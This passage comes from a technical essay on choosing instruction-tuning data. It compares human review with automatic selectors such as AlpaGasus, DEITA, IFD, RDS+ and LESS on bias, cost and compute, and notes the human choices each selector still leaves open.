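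The experiments so far concern writing and rating, and research on human selection itself is scarce. The nearest study is a survey experiment on data cleaning, the work of finding and repairing faulty records. AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026), in *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, gave 51 people, most of them in technical jobs, small tables of invented individuals based on Canadian census data. In one task, participants had to flag records that looked incorrect or suspicious. Two of the records were unusual but valid, and 31 people flagged at least one. In another table, the only oddities were in the formatting, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals or an income without a dollar sign, and 29 people flagged at least one of those records.

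If people treat instruction data in the same way, they may throw out good examples because they look strange. They might reject a request in a regional dialect or a correct answer without punctuation, and could therefore keep only a small share of a whole group of examples. Similarly, the language experts who reviewed Alpaca for *CoachLM* set some examples aside for being too specialised.

The experiment probably overstates the problem, though. The task was to flag suspicious records, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of an unusual one. A data cleaner would also normally look into a flagged record before deleting it. The researchers tested their results against their own assumption that a careful person would flag such records no more than 10% of the time, which seems strict when the task is to look for suspicious records.

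Participants also saw which records an expert had flagged and could revise their answers. Of the 46 who changed at least one answer, 31 moved towards the expert. AbdElazim and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. But following an expert can be sensible, and no comparison group revised its answers without seeing the expert's flags. The result still suggests that reviewers who see a colleague's decision first will not give an independent second opinion.

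Automated advice had less influence. Participants filled in a missing education level for a 35-year-old teacher, then learned that a model recommended "high school". Only five of the 51 switched to it. This is mildly encouraging for teams that have people check an automatic selector's choices. However, the recommendation was implausible, and a subtler mistake might have persuaded more people.

Experience did not clearly protect participants from bias. People in data-focused jobs were less likely to reject unusual records but more likely to follow the expert, while senior staff showed more bias on most measures. These subgroups were small, and the researchers treat the differences as exploratory. They also examined only the participants' decisions and did not train a model on the cleaned data.

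Direct evidence on instruction data would not be hard to collect. Two panels could independently choose examples from the same pool, and researchers could compare how often each panel kept each kind of request. If the rates differed by more than chance, at least one panel would have a slant relative to the pool. Adding an automatic selector and a random sample would also test premise 4.

### Whether the bias reaches the model

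Bias in a training set is mainly a concern if the model picks it up, and models clearly did in the question-writing datasets. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the pattern in the guidelines, then tested them on questions with and without it. On the six datasets where they tried two sizes of the T5 model, the smaller version scored about 16% lower on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and the larger version scored about 8% lower. Training on all the available questions reduced these gaps to about 10% and 3%. The larger version had only 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards, so today's models may be less sensitive to such patterns.

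Another line of research asks whether instruction tuning gives models human errors of reasoning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted classic psychology experiments for language models. One concerns the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. If the chances are 25% and 20% instead, they tend to prefer the larger prize, even though the ratio between the chances is the same. The researchers scored each bias as

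bias score = share choosing the target answer in the biasing version − share choosing it in the neutral version

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the same direction as humans. For the certainty effect, the pretrained model Mistral scored 0.03 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.29. Another test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On logically valid arguments, the score rose from −0.03 for T5 to 0.50 for Flan-T5, its instruction-tuned version. Scores also rose in most of the other comparisons, though Flan-T5 scored lower than T5 on one of the tests involving a decoy product.

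A pretrained model can score near zero because its answers don't depend on the question, so a low score doesn't establish that the tuned version learned the bias from people who wrote instruction data. In the decoy tests, an early version of GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. When the researchers showed the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated questions to demonstrate the format, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. In that case, the bias seems to have been present before tuning. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low, however, and the paper doesn't determine where the biases came from.

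Two years later, three of the same researchers tried to determine the source of the biases by swapping instruction datasets between models (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*). They tuned the pretrained models T5 and OLMo separately on Flan and Tulu-2, repeated each combination three times with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in each model. Models tuned on the same dataset should have resembled each other if instruction data caused the biases, and models with the same pretrained base should have done so if the biases came from pretraining.

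The instruction data had some effect, but the pretrained base had a larger one. The researchers used a score that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping the models by pretrained base gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. A more detailed comparison, using individual test scenarios, gave 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the instruction data, both statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

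All of these scores are close to zero, so neither grouping is clear. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so it is hard to attribute the result to the pretraining text alone. The researchers used a form of tuning that needs less computing power for the main experiment, though not for the Llama 2 and Mistral models. More importantly for premise 2, the experiment compared two datasets without varying who had written or selected the examples. It suggests that changing the instruction data, whoever selects it, is an inefficient way to remove errors of reasoning.

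If tuning mostly teaches a model which style and format to use with people, as Zhou and colleagues propose, biases in tone and format are the most likely to pass from human data to the model. A small amount of data can be enough to change how a model responds. Adding 30 handwritten conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples greatly improved the model's ability to hold a conversation. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained extensively on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

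### Reducing human bias

Several of these researchers suggest remedies, which weakens the argument that people should be replaced because they are biased. Geva and colleagues recommend checking during data collection whether a model performs well on examples from new writers, and having different people write the training and test examples. This would make the bias visible in test results, though it wouldn't remove it. LIMA tried to separate its writers this way but only partly succeeded.

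Parmar and colleagues propose giving each writer a different random selection of sample questions from a growing and varied collection. Variety seems to matter more than the number of sample questions. In five of their 14 datasets, the common pattern was even more frequent in the collected questions than in the guidelines, and most of those five had more sample questions than average.

For ratings, Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated annotators, or carefully combining the views of several annotators. Clear criteria also help direct raters' attention. In their study, people who had first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. The same effect can bias scores if the checklist leaves something out, so a team that wants its raters to notice false confidence should probably mention it in the guidelines.

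The rule for combining reviewers' votes can itself create selector bias. Suppose each of five reviewers independently approves 95% of maths answers and 80% of answers about politics. If all five must approve an example, the set keeps 77% of the maths answers but only 33% of the political ones. If the same reviewers hold the same opinions but only a majority must approve, the set keeps more than 99% of the maths answers and 94% of the political ones.

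## The cost of manual and automatic selection

Papers that call manual selection expensive rarely give a figure. In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues use "laborious" to describe writing varied prompts and full answers in a uniform style. Choosing existing examples took less effort, because they did most of it with rules and random sampling. Calculating what selection alone would cost on a pool of known size would better test premise 1, that manual selection is costly.

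### Reading a whole pool

Reading all 52,002 Alpaca examples at one minute each would take one person 867 hours, or about five months of full-time work. At £13 an hour, roughly what Hosking and colleagues' online workers earned, this would cost about £11,300, or roughly $15,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. Having three people read each example would triple the cost.

One minute is enough to form a quick impression of a short answer, but not to check its facts. The *CoachLM* experts spent 129 person-days, or about ten minutes per pair including rewriting, assuming an eight-hour working day. At that pace, the whole pool would take about 8,900 hours. Careful reading without rewriting probably takes between one and ten minutes per pair.

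The cost also depends on how many examples the team wants. Suppose it needs 1,000 that meet a fixed standard, and 17.7% of the pool meets it, the share that ChatGPT kept for AlpaGasus. A reviewer who takes examples in random order would have to read about 5,600, taking 94 hours and costing about £1,200. The team needs to read the whole pool only if it wants the very best examples or a large set.

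Manual selection is impractical at the scale of deployed models. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* includes a pool of 4.8 million examples. Reading each one for a minute would take nearly 80,000 hours, or about 40 years for one person working full time. The paper's preferred automatic method processed the same pool in 87 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. At an assumed $5 an hour, this would cost about $435.

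### Scoring the same pool with a model

An LLM rater is a large language model prompted to give each training example a quality score. Providers charge for these models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. With a typical Alpaca example included, the rating prompt that Chen and colleagues used for AlpaGasus is roughly 200 tokens long, and the score and explanation add about 100. Scoring the whole pool takes about 10.4 million input tokens and 5.2 million output tokens. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, this costs $182, about an eightieth of the cost of the human readers. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each score, the total would rise to about $1,480, a tenth of the human cost.

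Cheaper models reduce the cost further. DataMaster, a selection agent from Zhou and colleagues (2026; a separate team from LIMA's), uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to rate examples. Calls to that model cost about $4 per selection task, which covers scoring more than 10,000 examples. That is less than $0.0004 per example, or under $21 for a pool of Alpaca's size with examples of similar length.

The gap looks even larger when specialists have to judge the answers. If a doctor or an experienced programmer charged $100 an hour and needed ten minutes per example, reviewing 52,002 examples would cost about $867,000, while the cost of the model's tokens would barely change.

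But a team that needs specialists to judge the answers also needs them to check whether the rater can be trusted. Having them check a random 500 examples would cost about $8,300. If the rater were wrong a fifth of the time, a sample of that size would estimate its error rate to within about four percentage points. Automatic selection would still cost about a hundredth as much as full review, but 98% of that cost would be human labour. If the specialists found the rater unreliable, the team would have no cheap way to select the data.

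### What AlpaGasus saved

In AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues used automatic selection to reduce the training set from 52,002 examples to 9,229. This cut the estimated cost of tuning a 7-billion-parameter model from $27.31 to $4.78, and of tuning a 13-billion-parameter model from $225.28 to $40.96.

The estimated savings cover only training. They are calculated by multiplying training time by the price of renting the chips from Amazon, which leaves out the cost of the 52,002 scoring calls. Training on a random set of 9,229 examples would save the same amount and require no scoring, so selection can be credited with any improvement in the model but not with the lower training cost.

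Scoring the pool at DataMaster's rate would use up nearly all of the $22.53 saved on training the smaller model. At the higher token prices assumed above, scoring would cost $182, more than six times as much as training on the whole of Alpaca. The team could spread that cost over several training runs, but it would need nine runs of the smaller model to recover it. Scoring a pool of this size is therefore worth paying for if it produces a better model, but it would rarely save money on training.

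### When selection repays its own compute

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, put selection and training on a single budget. If D is the pool, S the selected set and K the total computation available, a team has to satisfy

cost of training on S + cost of scoring every example in D ≤ K

Training costs depend on the examples kept, but scoring costs depend on the whole pool. A selector that finds excellent data can therefore still be a poor use of the budget if scoring the pool is too expensive.

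They compared four selectors with random selection on a pool of about 270,000 examples, training more than 600 models. Each selector uses a small query set of examples from a particular task to find data suited to that task. BM25, an old search-engine formula, favours examples that share words with the query set. A small embedding model favours those with similar meanings. The perplexity method uses a language model to measure how hard each text is to predict. LESS, which needs the most compute, calculates how training on each example would change the model and favours examples that would help with the query set.

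The table compares the compute needed to score the pool with the compute needed to train once on all of it, calculated from Yin and Rush's operation counts. In both columns, a 7-billion-parameter model does the scoring for perplexity and LESS.

| Selector | Scoring cost when training a 7B model | Scoring cost when training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Small embedding model | 1% | 0.1% |
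| Perplexity | 34% | 3% |
| LESS | 184% | 17% |

For a 7B model, scoring the pool with LESS takes more computation than training on every example in it. When Yin and Rush compared training sets of equal size without counting the computation used for scoring, LESS consistently did best. When they counted it, BM25 and the small embedding model were the better choices for 7B and 13B models. Perplexity and LESS overtook them only at 70B, and only for training sets larger than about 5% of the pool. From the fitted curves, they estimate that the trained model should be about five times the size of the scoring model for perplexity to be worth the computation, and about ten times for LESS.

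LESS can reuse much of its scoring calculation across target tasks, but with a 7B model on one of the benchmarks, it needed ten tasks to match the best low-compute methods and twenty to beat them.

These experiments may somewhat understate the value of compute-heavy selectors because each model saw its training data only once. Many teams train on the data two or three times, which increases the compute needed for training but not for scoring. The experiments didn't include LLM raters. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025), which covers data selection in general, similarly reports that no method consistently beats the others, or even random selection, across different budgets.

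### The break-even point at 326,000 examples

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* repeats the comparison with a pool of 5.8 million examples. Its best method, RDS+, runs every example through a language model and keeps those whose internal representations resemble the query set's. For the same total computation, RDS+ beats random selection only when it selects about 326,000 examples or more.

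The paper's cost formulas help to explain why the break-even point is so high. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter when a model only reads it and 6 when the model trains on it. If P is the number of examples in the pool and D is now the number selected, the formulas give

scoring cost ÷ training cost = P / (3D)

When RDS+ selects 10,000 examples, a common size in research papers, scoring takes 194 times as much compute as training. When it selects 326,000, scoring takes about six times as much, so a team choosing at random could train on 2.3 million examples with the same total compute. The examples RDS+ selects have to be good enough to make up for a training set a seventh of the size.

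The figure of 326,000 is approximate and specific to this pool and method. A smaller pool or a smaller scoring model would lower it. In one test, average results with a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer were only about a point lower than with a 7-billion-parameter one. The formulas also seem to count two passes over the pool where one should be enough, and using one would halve the scoring compute. LESS, on the other hand, needed so much compute at this scale that the researchers couldn't run it on the full pool.

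By the same rule of thumb, a 70B LLM rater that processes 300 tokens per example uses about three times as much computation as training a 7B model on that example for three epochs, if the example is 100 tokens long. Automatic selection is cheap compared with human labour, but it can take more computation than simply training on more data.

### The human work that remains

Automatic selection also needs some human labour, which cost estimates usually leave out. For AlpaGasus, people wrote the rating prompt, chose accuracy as the quality to rate, and set the passing score at 4.5 after looking at the distribution of scores. Lowering it to 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 examples instead of 9,229. Three people then compared the resulting model with one trained on all of Alpaca, using 160 test prompts. This is far less work than reading 52,002 examples, and most of it doesn't grow with the dataset.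 But a new application may need a new prompt, threshold and checks.

Methods that use a query set need somebody to supply it. Yin and Rush found that a little over 50 examples were enough for BM25 and the embedding model. Most of the query examples in their experiments, and in those with RDS+, came from existing benchmarks, so obtaining them cost almost nothing. A company building an assistant for insurance claims would probably have to write its own examples.

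DataMaster automates more of this work. A user writes a request, such as one for correct, step-by-step maths solutions with answers that can be verified, and a language model then makes the decisions in four stages:

1. If the pool covers several subjects, it labels groups of similar examples and keeps the relevant groups.
2. It inspects the data by running small programs, then writes filtering rules, such as length limits and phrases that indicate a refusal.
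3. It decides how much weight to give each of four measures of what the model being trained could learn from an example.
4. It writes a scoring guide for the task, scores the remaining examples in batches of ten, and keeps the best.

Automatic selection takes over much of the manual inspection and rule-writing that Zhou and colleagues set out to remove. People still write the request and decide how many examples to keep, which was 10,000 in every experiment. The developers also chose the four measures, wrote the prompts for each stage, and set default limits that the model can override. Other users can reuse those choices, so the labour per task may be small. However, the experiments compare benchmark scores and don't measure how many hours a developer saves.

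The reported cost of $4 is also incomplete, because it covers only the calls to DeepSeek's model and not the third stage, which runs on the team's own chips. For one of that stage's measures, DataMaster takes a training step on each remaining example, records how much the model changed, and then undoes the step. The largest medical pool has 410,000 examples, so choosing 10,000 of them could take hundreds of thousands of these steps. AlpaGasus's figures, by contrast, include the cost of the chips but omit the scoring calls.

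### Cost as a reason to automate

On cost alone, a team that needs a large set and would otherwise pay people to read the pool should automate, while one that needs a thousand examples can often afford to choose them by hand. Both should try random selection first, since it costs less than either method and many automatic methods don't beat it when given the same amount of computation.

A cheaper selector does not necessarily reduce bias. BM25 costs almost nothing to run, but it ranks examples higher when they share words with the query set. If the query set is in American English, BM25 can rank a question about trucks above the same question about lorries.

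## How automatic selectors work and where human choices remain

The best argument for premise 4, the claim that automatic selection is less biased, is that a program applies one rule to every example, such as dropping every response that scores below 4.5. Someone who spends five months reading the Alpaca dataset will be more tired or stricter on some days than on others, and may judge the 40,000th example by a different standard from the 40th.

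A scoring program also has no personal interests or workload to influence its choices. LIMA's writers drew on their own interests, and the *CoachLM* experts excluded a request for the chords of an E minor scale as too specialised. A scoring program processes such a request in the same way as any other, though it may still give it a low score.

Chen and colleagues offer another reason to automate. Capable models write eloquently even when they are wrong, which makes their errors harder for people to notice. Hosking and colleagues' online workers also had trouble noticing errors in assertive responses. But this supports automatic rating only if the rating model notices the errors people miss.

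Anyone with the pool, the code and the settings can repeat an automatic selection, calculate how much of any group was kept, and change one setting to see which examples drop out. A human reviewer can't redo last month's judgements under slightly different instructions. Some selectors are easier to repeat than others. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross*, rank them partly on reproducibility, which depends on the number of models to train, the number of steps, and whether the code is public. They find that methods with more targeted measures of quality produce larger improvements with less data but are less practical to use. If a selector relies on ChatGPT, outsiders can repeat the scoring only while OpenAI still offers the same version of the model.

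### Asking a language model for a score

AlpaGasus is a simple case of an LLM rater. Its prompt shows ChatGPT an instruction, any accompanying input and the response, then asks for a rating of the response's accuracy from 0 to 5. ChatGPT writes the score on one line and an explanation below it. The program keeps an example x from the pool V if its score reaches a threshold τ:

S = {x in V : G(x, p) ≥ τ}

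Here G is the rater, p is the prompt, and τ is 4.5. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid "any potential bias" in the explanation, but nothing in the procedure checks whether ChatGPT follows it. ChatGPT also writes the score before the explanation, and because a language model produces text from left to right, the explanation can't improve the score.

Chen and colleagues trained models on the 9,229 examples that passed, on all 52,002, and on a random 9,229. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to prompts from four test sets, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The filtered data produced better models than either alternative, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the human comparison of the 13B models, the model trained on filtered data won on 63 of the 160 prompts by majority vote, tied on 64 and lost on 33. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, since 63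 wins is about three standard deviations above the 48 expected from equally good models on the 96 prompts with a winner.

Results on standard benchmarks were closer. The table gives the scores of the 7B models.

| Benchmark | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
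| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

On MMLU, the 7B model scored about two points lower when trained on the filtered set than on the full one, and the 13B model's score fell similarly, from 47.89 to 46.12. The drop probably comes from training on fewer examples rather than from the filter's choices. Training on a random 9,229 examples lowered the 7B model's score by 3.93 points, and choosing the 9,229 by the filter's scores recovered 1.85 of them. A developer who cares most about this kind of test might therefore do better with the full set.

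Human choices in this procedure affected which examples were kept. Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate accuracy because they thought it was close to what people expect of a response. When they asked about helpfulness instead, about 2,000 examples were enough to train a model that beat the full-set model on three of the four test sets. The threshold of 4.5 also separates examples that are hard to tell apart. A response about reducing plastic waste scored 4.5 and was kept, while a comparison of commercial and investment banks scored 4.0 and was removed. ChatGPT explained the two scores in much the same way, saying that each response was informative but could have given more specific examples. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 produced a larger training set, and the model trained on it beat the full-set model on two test sets but showed no advantage on the other two.

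A team also has to choose the rater. Chen and colleagues replaced ChatGPT, which had scored in half points, with Claude 2, which scored in whole points, and about 8,000 examples passed. The model trained on those examples beat the model trained on the full set on three of the four test sets, so the choice of rater made little difference to the conclusion in this case.

The choice of language model made a large difference in another experiment. Parkar, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELECTLLM*, gave three language models the same prompt and had each choose 3,000 of Dolly's instructions without seeing the responses. The prompt asked for instructions that were clear, complex, detailed and varied. The researchers then tuned the same model on each selection and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.12 when tuned on GPT-3.5's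 choices, 5.00 on Gemma 2's and 3.36 on Llama 3.1's, compared with 5.44 on a random selection. On a second test, however, all three beat random selection. A team that reports only that it selected data with a language model therefore leaves out an important detail by not naming the model.

### DEITA's combination of scores

A rater that sees examples one at a time may not distinguish between them very well. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* reports that ChatGPT tends to give similar scores to most examples. Its own selector, DEITA, gets finer distinctions by having ChatGPT compare several versions of the same example:

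1. ChatGPT takes 2,000 random instructions from Alpaca and rewrites each one five times, making it more complex every time, for instance by adding constraints or reasoning steps.
2. ChatGPT sees all six versions together, ranks them, and gives each a complexity score.
3. A 7B language model trains on these scores until it can predict the complexity of any instruction, which avoids the cost of sending the whole pool to ChatGPT.
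4. The same procedure produces a second model that scores the quality of responses. This time ChatGPT's rewrites aim to make the response more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed.
5. The program multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score and sorts the pool. It then works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one it has already kept, until it has 6,000.

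A 13B model trained on examples DEITA selected from a pool of 300,000 scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for one trained on 6,000 random examples. AlpaGasus's method scored 5.61, below random selection, which conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cost of ChatGPT limited that method to a sixth of the pool. The pool was also better than Alpaca, so a filter for inaccurate responses had less to remove.

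DEITA's definition of quality comes from the prompt for the rewrites. If ChatGPT ranks the more detailed versions higher, as the researchers intend, the scoring model will learn to score detail highly. This is the kind of human inductive bias that Yang and colleagues describe.

Multiplying the scores is also a choice, and it affects how examples rank. An example with a complexity of 6 and a quality of 1 ranks below one that scores 3 on both if the scores are multiplied (6 to 9), but above it if they are added (7 to 6). For conversations, DEITA adds up the complexity scores of the separate turns, so a long series of easy questions can outscore one hard question. Its authors say they wanted to keep the combination as simple as possible, which is reasonable.

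### Scores based on a model's loss

Some selectors measure how well a model predicts an example instead of asking for a rating. For each token in a response, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss L is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it)

perplexity = exp(L)

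A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

This formula doesn't determine which examples to keep. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* tests a selector that keeps the responses with the highest perplexity, treating these as the difficult ones. Parkar and colleagues test one that keeps those with the lowest, taking low perplexity as a sign of fluent text. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* tries both the highest and the middle of the range.

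Perplexity also mixes up two kinds of difficulty. A response may be hard to predict because the instruction is hard to follow, or because the response contains unusual names. To separate them, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, compare the loss on the response when the model sees the instruction with the loss when it doesn't. The ratio is the IFD score, short for instruction-following difficulty:

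IFD = L(response | instruction) / L(response)

Two made-up examples show how it works.

| Example | Loss with the instruction | Loss without it | IFD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

In example A, the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. This might be a request to correct the grammar of a sentence, where the sentence already contains most of the answer. The instruction hardly helps in example B, which might be a request for a story, since "write a story about a fox" gives little information about what the fox will do. The method keeps examples with high scores, so it ranks B above A. A selector that kept the examples with the highest perplexity would rank A above B, because the loss with the instruction is higher for A.

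Wang and colleagues' survey reverses the meaning of the score, saying that higher scores indicate examples where the instruction "significantly influences the output". Li and colleagues state that a higher score means the instruction helps less, and *T-SHIRT* (2025), which builds a later selector on the same score, agrees. The survey's formula gives the same numbers as the original, so only its explanation is wrong. A reader who trusted that explanation and wanted influential instructions might think the high-scoring examples looked wrong and change the rule to keep low scores. Li and colleagues tried keeping low scores as a check, and this produced the worst models of any method in that comparison.

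In the full method, a model first learns the basics of following instructions by training briefly on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 groups of similar instructions. It then calculates the IFD score of every example in the pool. Finally, the program discards examples that score above 1 and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest, usually 5% or 10% of the pool. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the response harder to predict, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the two don't belong together.

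With this cutoff, the method ranks an example scoring 0.99 among the best and rejects one scoring 1.01, although the instruction makes almost no difference to the prediction in either case. Some mismatched pairs will probably score just under 1 and rank near the top.

The method still did well in its authors' tests. Three people compared a model tuned on the top 5% of Alpaca with the original Alpaca model on 100 prompts. The model tuned on less data won 49 times, tied 25 times and lost 26 times. With the top 10% of WizardLM, a pool of more complex instructions, the result was 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, which is too close to show a difference.

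Li and colleagues call their approach "self-guided" because the model being trained does the scoring. People still choose how much preliminary training it gets, where to put the cutoff, and how many examples to keep. Li and colleagues also chose to divide the losses, though they could have subtracted them just as easily. Subtraction gives a quantity closely related to pointwise mutual information, an established measure of association with which they compare their score. Suppose the instruction lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.3 for one example and from 3.0 to 2.4 for another. The instruction helps more with the first example if the losses are divided, because that loss halves, but more with the second if they are subtracted, because that loss falls by 0.6 instead of 0.3.

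### Similarity to a query set

IFD scores and accuracy ratings do not depend on what the finished model will be used for. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes this criticism of quality filters in general. With the same pool and settings, such a filter selects the same data for a tax assistant as for a model that writes poetry. Selectors that use a query set avoid this problem.

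RDS+, from *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, works in four steps:

1. A language model processes every example in the pool and in the query set. For each token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The program averages the hidden states of each example into one embedding. Token i of L tokens has the weight i / (1 + 2 + … + L), so the tokens of a four-token text count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Later tokens count for more because a hidden state reflects only the text up to that point.
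3. The program compares each embedding from the pool with each one from the query set by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
4. It goes through the query examples in turn, adding the closest match for each, then the next closest, until the training set is full.

For two embeddings a and b, the similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

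To build a single training set for several tasks, RDS+ selects examples for each task in turn, which prevents one part of the query set from dominating the selection. When the researchers instead averaged each example's scores across the tasks, the average benchmark result dropped from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarity scores were generally higher for the school maths problems in the query set than for the chat prompts, so averaging would probably have filled the training set with examples suited to maths.

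The few examples in the query set strongly influence the selection. The researchers used only eight queries for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, so when RDS+ selects 10,000 training examples for it, each query determines about 1,250 of them. If one query is about shopping, more than a thousand training examples may be selected because they resemble a shopping problem.

The researchers also tested the effect of changing the query set by replacing queries from the test benchmarks with difficult user prompts from a collection called Arena Hard. The average result barely changed on one pool. On another, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 80.2 to 84.5, while the score on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, fell from 90.2 to 66.3. The pool, the program and the number of examples were the same for both query sets, so the human choice of queries strongly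 affected the model's reading comprehension.

LESS also uses a query set, but it compares the effects of training instead of the texts. A gradient describes how a small training step on an example would change a model's parameters. If a training example z and a query example z′ have gradients that point the same way, training on z should also improve the model's prediction of z′. For a basic training step of size η, the change in the loss on z′ is approximately

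change in loss ≈ −η ⟨gradient for z′, gradient for z⟩

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a selector. A model first trains on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (passes through the data), and the program saves a copy of the model after each one. For each copy, it calculates the gradient of every example in the pool, adjusts it for how language models normally train, and compresses it to 8,192 numbers. It does much the same for the query examples, averaging the gradients within each subtask. Each training example's score is its highest similarity to any subtask, and the program keeps the top 5%. Unlike RDS+, this rule doesn't guarantee each subtask a share of the training set.

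Xia and colleagues, who developed LESS, found that their original formula favored short responses. A response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and this average tends to be smaller for longer responses. Models trained on the short responses it selected did markedly worse. The researchers corrected this by replacing the raw product in the formula with cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients. This single change applied to the whole pool, which illustrates how a consistent slant can be easier to correct in a program than in a person.

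Teams still have to choose a representation without clear guidance from the evidence, because researchers disagree about which one to use. In tests by the developers of RDS+, it did better than LESS on average. But *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), which tests representations and selection rules separately, finds that only gradient-based similarity to the query set consistently predicts performance. Combining gradients with a turn-taking rule often worked best for small training sets, but the advantage shrank for larger ones, and no method was best in every setting.

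### Rules for variety

A selector that scores examples one by one can fill a training set with near-copies. If a pool contains 50 versions of the same excellent question about photosynthesis, the selector correctly gives each a high score and keeps all 50. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* criticizes LESS and similar methods for ignoring how the chosen examples relate to one another.

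Diversity rules also compare examples with each other. One approach divides the pool into clusters of examples with similar embeddings and takes some from each. The clustering is often done with k-means, which places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Another approach, k-centre greedy, keeps adding whichever example is furthest from everything chosen so far. Parkar and colleagues use k-means to help divide the instructions into groups of equal size, then have an LLM rater pick a few from each.

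DEITA uses a simpler rule. As it works down its sorted list, it compares each example with the most similar one it has already kept, and uses a limit of 0.9 to decide whether to add it. In the paper, the rule is to add an example if its cosine *distance* from that neighbour is below 0.9. An exact copy has a distance of zero, so this rule would add every duplicate and reject only the most unusual examples. The limit must apply to similarity instead. One benefit of a written rule is that any reader can catch such a mistake by checking the rule against its purpose.

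All of these rules use an embedding model to measure similarity, and people choose that model. Parkar and colleagues tested a selector that clusters the pool and then applies k-centre greedy, using two different embedding models. They selected 1,000 examples from Dolly, tuned a model on them, and measured how similar its responses were to the reference answers. The scores were 0.359 with one embedding model and 0.617 with the other, against 0.589 for random selection. On a cleaned version of Alpaca, the two scores were much closer, at 0.598 and 0.610, but both were below the 0.653 for random selection. A diversity rule can therefore perform much worse than random selection if its similarity measure doesn't suit the pool.

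The number of clusters also matters. If a program divides a pool into 100 clusters and takes the same number of examples from each, a cluster of 50 examples contributes as many as a cluster of 5,000, so it keeps a hundred times the share of its examples. A team may want this, but the selection no longer matches the pool's mix, as also happened with LIMA's sampling from Stack Exchange.

Teams must also decide how much quality to give up for variety, and the evidence conflicts. Li and colleagues found that choosing for diversity alone did about as well as choosing at random. Their high-scoring examples were also bunched together, which led them to question whether a training set needs to cover every kind of instruction. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* reaches the opposite conclusion, because adding its diversity rule, which is based on similarity between examples, raised MT-Bench scores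 from 5.82 to 6.17 on a strong pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 on a weaker one. The second gain is weaker evidence, because a random selection of the same size from the weaker pool scored 4.93 in the paper's other experiments, higher than the 4.68 with the diversity rule. The setups may have differed, but random selections seem to vary enough to hide an effect of this size.

### What people still decide

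These are the main choices that the four kinds of selector leave to people.

| Selector | What people choose |
|---|---|
| LLM rater | The rating model, the prompt, the quality it names, and the passing score |
| Loss-based score | The scoring model, the formula, which scores to keep, and any cutoff |
| Similarity to a query set | The query examples, the representation, and how to combine the scores |
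| Diversity rule | The embedding model, the number of clusters or similarity limit, and the balance with quality |

People also choose the pool and, in most cases, the size of the training set.

Researchers can automate some of these choices. Instruction Mining, one of the methods in Wang and colleagues' survey, combines measures such as instruction length and perplexity in a linear equation. Its developers tuned models on subsets of varying quality, recorded each model's loss on a test set, and fitted the equation to the results. This fitting sets the weight of each measure, but people still have to choose the measures and the test set, and a different test set could give length a different weight.

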